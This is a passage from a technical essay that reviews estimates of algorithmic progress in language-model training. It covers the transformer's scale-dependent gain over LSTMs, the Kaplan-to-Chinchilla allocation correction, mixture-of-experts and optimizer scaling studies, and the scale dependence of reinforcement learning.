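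Gundlach and colleagues also exaggerate the Kaplan rule's preference for large models. The 2020 study states the rule in terms of the compute a run would need with very small batches. Training takes twice that much at the batch size the study considers a good compromise between speed and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have allowed for this, since they take the rule to recommend 4.68 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP, which is exactly what it gives for half that compute. Gundlach and colleagues enter the full amount, which would give 7.7 billion parameters.

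| Compute (FLOP) | Published gain | With refitted constants | With half the compute in the Kaplan rule | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 3.9 |

In an appendix to their preprint, Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain, at 1.75-fold for models of GPT-2's size and 4-fold for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. At PaLM's compute of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives 26-fold. With both changes it gives 5-fold, much closer to Ho and colleagues' result. However, Ho and colleagues used a less direct method. They took the lowest loss that the 2020 study's own formula predicts for each budget, then calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under Chinchilla's formula. The two formulas were fitted using different texts and tokenizers, so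 equal losses don't necessarily mean equal performance.

Even with better constants, the formula may not be accurate for badly unbalanced models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that a formula of Chinchilla's form fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters explained about 78 percent of the variation in loss among runs with other ratios. This is less of a concern for the Chinchilla study, because its runs covered many ratios. But *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, and on one collection of runs it had about a third of the error of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to larger models.

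A smaller correction wouldn't reduce Gundlach and colleagues' total. They calculated the 352-fold gain from switching to transformers by dividing the 1,300-fold gain of a well-balanced transformer by 3.7, their estimate of the gain from the correction. If the correction is worth 2.4-fold instead, the switch is worth about 550-fold and the total stays the same.

### Did developers follow the Kaplan rule?

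The calculation applies to a developer who followed the Kaplan rule exactly and then switched to the best allocation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what rule many developers were using. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that, because of hardware constraints, researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than the rule advised.

The largest models of the period had far too many parameters for their data, but most were less unbalanced than the Kaplan rule implies. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues consider this close to the Kaplan recommendation, but for GPT-3's compute, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule gives 0.2, and the version with half the compute gives about 0.5. The next table applies Chinchilla's formula to the actual sizes of four models. The gain is how many times more compute each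 model used than a well-balanced one would have needed for the same loss.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Gain, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

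If GPT-3's developers had followed Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule, the gain with the published constants would have been 11 instead of 3.0. All four models used at least 20 times more compute than the reconstruction's 2023 budget, and the gain should be smaller at that budget. A historical gain of 1.5 to 2.5 is therefore more plausible there than 3.7, though nobody has checked how developers of ordinary-sized models divided their compute between model size and data.

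### Correcting a mistake

Even if every developer had followed the Kaplan rule, it would be odd to count its correction as an invention like the transformer. If the 2020 study had included all the parameters and used better-tuned small models, it might have found the right rule. The models of 2023 would then have been just as efficient, without any later gain from correcting the rule.

Gundlach and colleagues' accounting has this problem too. They assume that the LSTM at the start of their comparison and the transformer at the end are both well balanced, and that only the transformer in the middle follows the mistaken rule. The correction therefore recovers efficiency that they had subtracted one step earlier. If the middle transformer had been well balanced too, they would have credited the full 1,300-fold gain to the transformer.

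On the other hand, the correction was new knowledge, and it saved compute. A developer planning a large training run in 2021 could not have looked up the right ratio of model size to data. The gain helps explain why models improved between 2020 and 2023, but it is a poor guide to future progress because developers can correct this mistake only once.

The mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew, but large experiments may not have been necessary to find it. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent using models with at most 901 million parameters, roughly the scale of the 2020 study. Each of their scaling experiments took between 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 budget. But they already knew which answer to look for. Hoffmann and colleagues did not, and they used much larger models.

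### Past the Chinchilla ratio

Developers now often train small models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) attributes this practice to the cost of inference, which means running the model after training. The Chinchilla rule accounts only for the cost of training, but a smaller model is also cheaper to run each time someone uses it.

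With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's formula suggests that a well-balanced model could match LLaMA-3 8B's loss with less than a fifth of its training compute. However, that model would have about 34 billion parameters, so it would need roughly four times as much compute to generate each token. If a model is widely used, the compute saved by making it smaller can easily exceed the extra compute used to train it. Measured only by training compute, though, choosing the smaller model counts as a loss of efficiency, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.2.

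## Do a few changes account for most of the total gain?

Gundlach and colleagues credit two changes with 88 percent of the gain they can reconstruct, and the transformer alone with 72 percent. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20 percent. Both teams calculate shares on a log scale, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the difference.

### Building the total

The reconstruction multiplies three factors, all taken at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

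| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under the Kaplan allocation | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All three | about 3,390 | 3.53 | 100% |

The published total is 3,360, and the small difference comes from rounding. "Everything else" is roughly the estimated 2-fold gain from mixture of experts multiplied by the 1.33-fold gain from replacing the 2017-style transformer with the modern one.

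If we divided up the compute saved instead of the logarithms, each change's share would depend on its place in the sequence. The LSTM needs about 3,390 units of compute to do what the final system does with one. The changes in the "everything else" row would account for 62 percent of the saving if they came first, cutting 3,390 units to about 1,300, but only 0.05 percent if they came last, cutting 2.6 units to one. On a log scale, their share is 12 percent either way.

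The shares are less sensitive than the total to the gap between the two networks' exponents. Varying that gap by 25 percent changes the total by a factor of 7 to 11. But if the other two factors stay the same, the transformer's share ranges only from 63 to 78 percent, and the combined share of the two changes ranges from 85 to 91 percent.

The division of credit between those two changes is less clear, because a lower estimate for the allocation correction shifts credit to the transformer. Using the more plausible historical value of 1.5 to 2.5 for the correction raises the transformer's share to between 77 and 83 percent.

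The first version of the study gave a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023 and a joint share of 91 percent for the scale-dependent gains. But that share is for the larger training runs of 2025, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Only the scale-dependent gains grow with compute, so their share is higher in larger runs. At the same compute, the revised fits would give about 89 percent.

### The remaining 6.5-fold

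The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from data selection, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents, or many smaller inventions they missed.

The 88 percent is a share of the listed gains only, so it is too high if missing inventions explain the gap. The transformer accounts for 59 percent of the full 22,000-fold gain, and the two changes together account for 72 percent, which is still most of it. The gap is also not very large, since ten more gains of 1.2-fold each would nearly close it.

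Some of the missing progress may already be included in the starting point. The LSTM in the experiments has a generic design that was available in 2012, but most of its training recipe dates from 2017. It also uses the AdamW optimizer, a cosine learning-rate schedule and GPT-2's tokenizer. Anything researchers learned about training recurrent networks between 2012 and 2017 therefore adds little or nothing to the reconstructed total, although Ho and colleagues' dataset, which starts in 2012, could reflect it.

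However, the gap may not mean much. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho sees no straightforward way to compare the two totals, because the observational estimates ignore scale dependence and so measure something slightly different. Ho broadly accepts that a few scale-dependent changes produced much of the measured progress, but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one study.

### Why the transformer gets 20 percent in one study and 72 in the other

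The disagreement comes mainly from the difference between Ho and colleagues' 7.2-fold gain and the 352-fold gain. The different totals explain little of it. On a log scale, the 7.2-fold gain would be 24 percent of a 3,360-fold total, and the 352-fold gain is 59 percent of a 22,000-fold total. Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Ho and colleagues' interval for the transformer's gain, 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, corresponds to shares of 12 to 39 percent.

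The most important reason is that Ho and colleagues gave all networks the same scaling exponents. If the transformer's real advantage grew as training runs got larger, that growth had to be counted elsewhere in the fit, most likely in the yearly rate of progress. Ho and colleagues partly allow for this, saying their figure could be too low if the transformer also gave developers a convenient way to use more compute productively.

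The difference in compute budgets does little to explain why the two teams' estimates of the gain differ. A larger budget should favour the transformer, yet Ho and colleagues report a smaller gain at 10²⁵ FLOP than Gundlach and colleagues do at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the gain depends heavily on the budget, but the 2017-style transformer's gain falls to 7 only at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is below the range of the fits, and a few hundred times less compute than all but the smallest models in Ho and colleagues' dataset used.

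The baselines also differ. Ho and colleagues compare transformers with all the other models in their dataset, which include LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks and state space models (a newer recurrent family). Their formula also includes the publication date, so the 7-fold gain is relative to other designs of the same year. Gundlach and colleagues compare the transformer with a plain one-layer LSTM, so their baseline doesn't reflect later improvements in other designs. The redesigned LSTMs of 2025, for example, roughly match transformers of the same size.

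If the extrapolation holds, 352 is the better estimate of how much more compute the old LSTM would have needed by 2023. But it is too high as an estimate of how far behind the field would be if nobody had invented the transformer, because researchers would have kept improving the alternatives.

### The same models against different references

The choice of reference model affects the measured pace of progress even more than it affects the transformer's share. In Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

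The growth comes entirely from the difference in exponents. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to compute to the power 0.39. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain is multiplied each year by

4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.73

This is growth of 73 percent a year. The published figure is 63 percent, and rounding in the exponents is too small to explain the difference, but the argument holds with either figure.

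The next table covers an imaginary developer who has a well-balanced mixture-of-experts transformer in 2017 and afterwards changes only the amount of compute, up to the 2023 budget. It assumes, as Gundlach and colleagues do, that mixture of experts gives a constant 2-fold gain.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer with the Kaplan allocation | Gain over a well-balanced dense transformer |
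|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 270 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 800 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2,400 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 7,200 | 7.4 | 2 |

The developer has invented nothing since 2017, but only the last column makes that obvious. Its algorithm seems to become 27 times more efficient in six years when compared with the LSTM, and its progress seems to start slowly and then speed up when compared with the dense transformer with the Kaplan allocation. The relevant comparison for a developer choosing how to train the next model is with the best algorithm already available.

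### Can a regression separate compute from time?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artifact of this kind. A commenter on the post objected that the dataset contains many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. If later models do no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a regression should find no algorithmic progress.

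The objection is correct for a dataset that contains only transformers, because one scaling law can then fit all the models. But if the same exponent also has to fit LSTMs, the regression can show progress that didn't happen. Suppose the true exponents are 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, nothing improves after the transformer, and the regression estimates 0.08 for both. Large transformers will then do better than the formula predicts from their compute. If compute in the sample grows 4.1-fold a year, this gap will appear as about 26 percent of false progress a year. If the regression uses the LSTM's exponent for both instead, the false progress is 73 percent a year.

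The false progress would shrink towards zero if the sample contained the same mix of small and large models every year. The models in Ho and colleagues' data span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, which helps. But their compute also rises over time, and the commenter agrees that this makes the results very noisy.

Even 73 percent a year is only about half the measured pace on a log scale, so growth in compute probably doesn't explain most of the trend. The initial jump from LSTMs to transformers is separate because it was real progress. Byrnes replied to the commenter that in the post he was claiming only that the procedure has odd properties that make its result easy to misunderstand, not that anyone had made a mistake.

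### Do inventions have a heavy-tailed distribution?

Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as extremely concentrated. A handful of their scale-invariant improvements are near or above 2-fold, and most are below 1.5-fold. This might suggest that the gains from inventions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the few largest items dominate the total however long the list gets. If so, forecasters would expect long quiet periods and an occasional invention as large as the transformer.

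Two large gains are not enough to show that gains follow a heavy-tailed distribution. One gain of 352, one of 3.7 and several of 2 or less would fit such a distribution, but they would fit equally well if small improvements followed an ordinary distribution and the field had changed its basic architecture once, for reasons that may never recur. The chance of another advance like the transformer is very different under these two explanations.

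The largest gain, from the LSTM to the transformer, is large mostly because of extrapolation. In very small models, the fitted scaling laws give the 2017-style transformer a gain of about 6-fold over the LSTM. The individual training curves imply only about 2.2-fold, which is the modern transformer's 5.9-fold gain over the LSTM divided by its 2.7-fold gain over the 2017-style transformer. A 2.2-fold gain doesn't stand out much from the gains of 1.87, 1.67 and 1.44 in the ablations.

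Counting the transformer as one invention is also debatable. Translation systems were already using attention by 2014. Residual connections, which let information bypass a layer and make deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition in 2015, and layer normalization followed in 2016. The 2017 design combined these ideas with others and removed the recurrence. If four ideas had contributed equally to the 352-fold gain, each would be worth about 4.3-fold, not much more than the published value of the allocation correction, and the list would have no outlier.

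It is unknown how the gain divides among the parts. One reason to count them as a single invention is that they may do little separately, as in the Model T analogy. But by the same reasoning, twenty small improvements that work well only together would count as one large invention.

Interactions like these can make the credit each change gets depend on the order of adoption, even on a log scale. AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain in small transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Suppose AdamW does nothing for an LSTM. If developers adopt AdamW first, it gets no credit and the transformer gets the full 352-fold gain. If they adopt the transformer first, it gets 211-fold and AdamW gets 1.67-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained both networks with AdamW, so their accounting follows the first order.

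One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each invention's contribution over every possible order of adding them. In this example, it would give the transformer a 272-fold gain and AdamW a 1.3-fold gain. Ho and colleagues instead used the method to divide improvements in performance between larger training runs and better algorithms, and attributed 60 to 95 percent to larger runs. Applying it to individual inventions quickly becomes impractical, because with ten inventions, researchers would have to train networks with all 1,024 combinations, preferably at several scales.

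### Amodei's compute multipliers

In the 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes a steadier process, the regular supply of 1.2-fold, 2-fold and occasional 10-fold "compute multipliers" mentioned earlier. He guesses that together they now produce about a 4-fold gain per year. He compares this with the 1.68-fold annual gain in a 2020 paper by his team. That rate matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition.

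The essay doesn't specify how often gains of each size occur. For example, ten 1.2-fold gains, two 2-fold gains and one 10-fold gain every four years would multiply to about 250-fold, or about 4-fold a year. The 10-fold gain would have a log share of 42 percent, and the ten smallest gains together would have 33 percent. Progress in this example is still uneven, but the small gains matter much more than in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, where everything except the two large changes adds up to 12 percent.

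But the two accounts cover different things. Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations in training up to 2023, while Amodei's examples are in dollars, such as a coding result that costs $5 million to reach instead of $10 million. His multipliers include ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, and he adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Using chips more efficiently can therefore count as a large multiplier for Amodei without changing the number of operations.

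Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity. It doubles the number of chips, but communication between them becomes a bottleneck and utilization falls to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent. Someone could count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiply it by the doubling in chips to get a 3-fold increase in effective compute, but the company is only doing twice as much computation as before.

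Some evidence suggests that a lot of engineering work goes into maintaining utilization rather than raising it. A reply to Byrnes's post lists utilization of 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 percent for PaLM in 2022, and 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024. These figures come from different hardware and very different numbers of chips, but they don't show a steady rise.

Whether Amodei's estimate double-counts anything depends on how people use it. If 4-fold a year means a fall in the cost of reaching a given result, the figure can include hardware and utilization, and forecasters can multiply it by growth in spending. But a forecaster who treats it as a gain in algorithms and multiplies it by growth in computation counts better hardware twice, because growth in computation already includes it. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei counts and hasn't shown that Amodei makes this error.

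Byrnes also finds the size of the claim implausible, because a 4-fold gain every year for seven years would total about 16,000-fold. When commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing only the current pace, Byrnes answered that the passage still implies at least 3,000-fold, partly because three 10-fold multipliers alone would make 1,000. But the essay is compatible with much less past progress than Byrnes infers, because Amodei says that progress has probably sped up a lot since 2020. If the yearly gain rose steadily from 1.68-fold in 2020 to 4-fold in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 117-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant 4-fold.

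### Is AI innovation lumpy?

The disagreement over whether progress comes mostly from a few large inventions or many small ones is older than language models. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that innovation in AI, as in other fields, comes mostly from many modest gains, so no single insight is likely to put one project far ahead of the rest.

The transformer doesn't fit the first half of this view well. At 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute used to train the smaller transformer of 2017, the fitted scaling laws already imply a gain of about 90-fold over the LSTM. Forethought quotes almost the same number from the first version of the study. This estimate is also an extrapolation, but direct comparisons in translation also showed gains of 20-fold to 60-fold. The transformer fits the second half of Hanson's view better. Google researchers published the design, OpenAI used it in its first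 GPT model a year later, and much of the gain came afterwards, as training runs grew across the field.

Byrnes also quotes a different claim, made in 2018 by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in some central areas of machine learning within three years. Byrnes associates this with the view that researchers quickly approach the best efficiency that their hardware and data allow. The opposing view is that there are always many improvements left to find, which take thousands of person-years and together bring gains of several orders of magnitude.

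Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly supports Christiano's side, because researchers seem to have found so little beyond the transformer and the allocation correction. This argument works only if the transformer counts as a paradigm shift. Byrnes's version of the view sets paradigm shifts aside, but Christiano's doesn't. The LSTM dates from 1997, and researchers took 20 years to replace it. Lack of compute can't be the whole reason, because the small transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations was already several times more efficient than the LSTM, and it took only about one three-hundredth of the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012.

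## Do inventions made after the transformer also gain more at large scale?

Mixture of experts probably gains more at large scale, though its advantage grows much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Newer optimizers bring smaller gains, with no strong trend as scale increases. Reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models of recent years, seems to work better in larger models, but there is too little evidence to tell how much better.

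### How mixture of experts saves compute

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative versions of each of these layers, called experts. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, so the other experts do no computation for it.

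Training compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters, those a given token uses, rather than the total. A model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 0.85 billion, but it can store far more of what it learns. This saves only arithmetic. The chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory and pass tokens between experts, and FLOP counts don't include this memory use or communication.

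Gundlach and colleagues intend their constant 2-fold gain as a conservative figure, and they base it partly on a comparison in image recognition. They acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but consider these to be outside the period they study.

### Why early studies found shrinking gains

The first large comparisons suggested that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models shrinks with scale. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) found that mixtures matched dense models with about a quarter of the compute at modest budgets. The gap narrowed at larger scale, but the largest mixture, with 1.1 trillion parameters, still consistently beat a dense model trained with the same compute.

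For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models in six sizes, with up to 512 experts per layer. Adding experts lowered the loss at every size, but by a smaller percentage in larger models. If that trend continued, dense models would eventually outperform routed ones.

However, Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that this produced the fading advantage. They ran more than 100 experiments in which they varied the amount of text as well as the model size, and fitted a scaling law to each kind of network:

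Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

Mixture: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the granularity, which measures how finely the model divides its experts. With G = 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token goes to eight of them, so the compute per token barely changes.

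A mixture-of-experts model's loss falls more slowly than a dense model's as parameters are added (an exponent of 0.115 against 0.126), but faster as training text is added (0.147 against 0.127). An experiment that enlarges the models but keeps the text fixed therefore shows only the comparison that is unfavourable to mixtures. Krajewski and colleagues find that the mixture's advantage widens when developers increase parameters and text in the best proportion.

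### How large is the gain, and how fast does it grow?

Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain passes 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The second figure is a very long extrapolation. Their largest mixture-of-experts model had 3.7 billion parameters, fewer than 100 million of them active, so none of their runs used much more than 10²⁰ FLOP. Their formula also predicts losses below 1.5 by 10²⁵ FLOP, lower than the irreducible loss of 1.69 in Chinchilla's formula. The two studies used different text and tokenizers, but a prediction that low is a reason for caution about the 40-fold estimate.

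Even the 20-fold figure is probably too high. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) usually found gains below 10-fold at the scales they tested. They attribute the difference partly to tuning, because Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, even though the best settings change with the compute budget. Krajewski and colleagues' models were also sparser, which raises the gain.

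Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first measured how the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and amount of training text change with compute, separately for dense models and mixture-of-experts models. They then varied the design of the mixture-of-experts models, mostly at budgets between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain over dense models rose as they activated a smaller share of the experts, and any given design gained more with more compute. The gain was highest with fairly small experts and fell when the experts were smaller still.

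In the fitted formula, the gain for a model that activates about 1 in 32 experts grows as compute to the power 0.10, from about 2.9-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 7.2-fold at 10²² FLOP.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction of a gain above 7-fold by training the 17.5-billion-parameter mixture described above and a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense model about 3.7 × 10²². Their final losses differed by only about 0.01, and the mixture averaged slightly higher across a large set of tests (45.5 against 44.0). This is the best single piece of evidence for a gain well above 2-fold, because it compares two models that were actually trained, at close to the 2023 compute budget.

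Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in a third study, *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They trained mixture-of-experts models at seven levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 98 percent of experts inactive, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. Sparser models had lower loss, by about the same amount at every budget. The dense model's loss curve flattens as compute grows, so the same improvement in loss can be a larger compute-equivalent gain at larger budgets.

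Abnar and colleagues don't report compute-equivalent gains, but their fitted formula implies them. The table shows these implied gains for one active expert per layer, alongside results from the other two studies.

| Study | Share of experts active | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | 1 in 8 | 3 | 4 at 10²¹ |
| Abnar and colleagues | 1 in 30 | 6 | 9 at 10²¹ |
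| Tian and colleagues | about 1 in 32 | 4.5 | 7 at 10²², 11 at 10²⁴ |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1 in 64 | 20 | over 40 at 10²⁵ |

At similar sparsity, the first two studies roughly agree about the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The figures for very sparse models are less reliable, because Abnar and colleagues' formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the data they fitted but only 68 percent in the sparsest models, which they had left out of the fit. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) again found that greater sparsity lowers the achievable loss at each of five compute budgets.

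Measuring gains by loss may overstate what a mixture-of-experts model can do. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, possibly because they do less computation per token when answering. In Tian and colleagues' test, the mixture scored 52 percent on one set of programming problems, against 35 for the dense model, but it scored only 36 percent on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the dense model scored 48.

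### What a growing gain would do to the reconstruction

At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 7.4-fold. Using this instead of 2-fold would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total from 3,360-fold to about 12,500-fold, which is within a factor of 2 of the observational estimate of 22,000-fold.

| Change | Log share with a 2-fold gain from mixture of experts | Log share with a 7.4-fold gain |
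|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 72% | 62% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 16% | 14% |
| Mixture of experts | 9% | 21% |
| Everything else | 3% | 3% |

If the gain from mixture of experts also grew with scale, the share of progress from scale-dependent changes would rise from 88 to 97 percent. The share from the two changes that originally made up the 88 percent would fall to 76 percent. This would support the claim that progress depends on scale, but slightly weaken the claim that two changes account for nearly all of it.

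This substitution is questionable for the years up to 2023 because the 7.4-fold gain requires many small experts, a design that researchers developed mostly in 2024 and later. Earlier mixtures used larger experts, and 2-fold may be a fair estimate for them. The 7.4-fold gain is better evidence about progress since 2023 than about the 22,000-fold total.

The transformer and mixture of experts both gain more at large scale, but the transformer's gain grows much faster. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.4, according to Gundlach and colleagues' fits. For mixture of experts, the studies in the table imply a factor between about 1.15 and 1.5. From 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, the transformer's gain grows about 35-fold, while the gain from mixture of experts grows 2.5-fold by Tian and colleagues' formula. A developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would still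 get a useful part of the benefit from mixture of experts.

### Do better optimizers help more in larger models?

Optimizers are a useful comparison because they change how a network learns without changing its architecture. If most inventions help more at larger scale, better optimizers should too.

The older switch from SGD to AdamW does not seem to help more at large scale. Besides the ablation in one small model, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes with SGD and found a scaling line almost parallel to AdamW's, so the gain was about the same throughout their range. But their SGD runs were noticeably less stable and worked poorly with the big batches that large runs need to keep thousands of chips busy, so AdamW's practical advantage in large runs is probably greater than its advantage in FLOP.

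Muon, a more recent optimizer, is a better test because researchers have tried it on larger models. While AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. This takes some extra matrix multiplication at each step.

Studies disagree about how much the Muon optimizer saves. *Muon* (2025), which tests it together with mixture of experts and a compressed form of attention, reports that it needs 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's FLOP to reach a given loss. This gain of about 2-fold was slightly larger in bigger models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of only 10 to 15 percent of the training tokens, or a gain of 1.11- to 1.18-fold, for models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters.

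The difference between the two results is much larger than the trend with model size in the first. Tuning could explain some of the difference. In one set of runs from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a 130-million-parameter model trained with Muon reached a loss of 3.296. When the learning rate declined over 20 percent of training instead of 80 percent, with nothing else changed, the loss rose 1.2 percent to 3.334. *Muon* reports final losses 2 to 4 percent lower than AdamW's, so one poor setting can produce a difference a third to a half as large as the optimizer's reported benefit. Tuning the old optimizer well at one model size and badly at another can also create a false trend in either direction.

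Muon might still help more in larger training runs, even if model size itself makes no difference, because those runs generally use larger batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon's advantage stayed constant or grew as batch size increased. In Tian and colleagues' fits for mixtures, the best batch size more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Even a 2-fold gain is small next to the transformer's several-hundred-fold gain, and models with 4 billion parameters are too small to show whether Muon's advantage grows, holds or disappears in the largest runs. The evidence so far suggests that optimizers are modest improvements whose gains change little with scale.

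### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

The gains discussed so far all come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers of reasoning models add a later stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes out solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought judges that this method has probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance in the last few years.

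This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it has a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, it will solve about 56 percent of the problems at least once. A weaker model with a 0.01 percent chance will solve only about 0.16 percent of them, so almost all its compute goes to attempts it learns nothing from.

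This suggests that reinforcement learning brings almost no benefit when the model's success rate is below some threshold. A larger pretrained model is more likely to be above it, but developers can also raise a small model's success rate by starting with easier problems or by first training the model to imitate worked solutions. A method that fails in a small model under one training recipe may therefore work under another.

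Small models also stop improving sooner, which is a second reason to expect scale dependence. Forethought cites several studies in which reinforcement learning levelled off at far lower performance on small models than on larger ones, which were also trained for longer. It adds that small models may not learn a wide enough range of behaviours.

An experiment by Abnar and colleagues offers indirect evidence. They tested existing Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used examples in the prompt to control the length of the written solutions. As solutions grew from a few words to around 70, accuracy rose from 20 to 70 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 1 to 5 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

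The larger model gained far more percentage points, but the smaller one improved by a larger factor, fivefold against 3.5-fold, so the comparison depends on how one measures improvement. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning. It shows that writing out a solution produces more additional correct answers in a more capable model, and reinforcement learning on reasoning relies on this ability to benefit from written-out solutions.

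### What a gain means after pretraining

The best-known estimate for reasoning models, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, comes from Ho and Berg of Epoch AI. They found in 2025 that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times more pretraining compute. Reasoning models also cost substantially more to run because they write long solutions before answering, so part of the improvement comes from using more compute on each question. This single estimate for early reasoning models does not show whether a model with a hundredth of the compute would have gained 10-fold, 2-fold or nothing.

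According to Forethought's August 2026 review, nobody has published a clean curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. One obstacle is that pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute can vary separately, and the gain could grow with one but not the other.

Plateaus create another difficulty, because a change of method can either help a model reach the same plateau sooner or raise the plateau. Reaching it sooner gives an ordinary compute-equivalent gain, but no such gain can be calculated for performance above the old plateau, since the old method never gets there. The two kinds of improvement can look alike early in training, so a short experiment on a small model may not show which kind a researcher has found.

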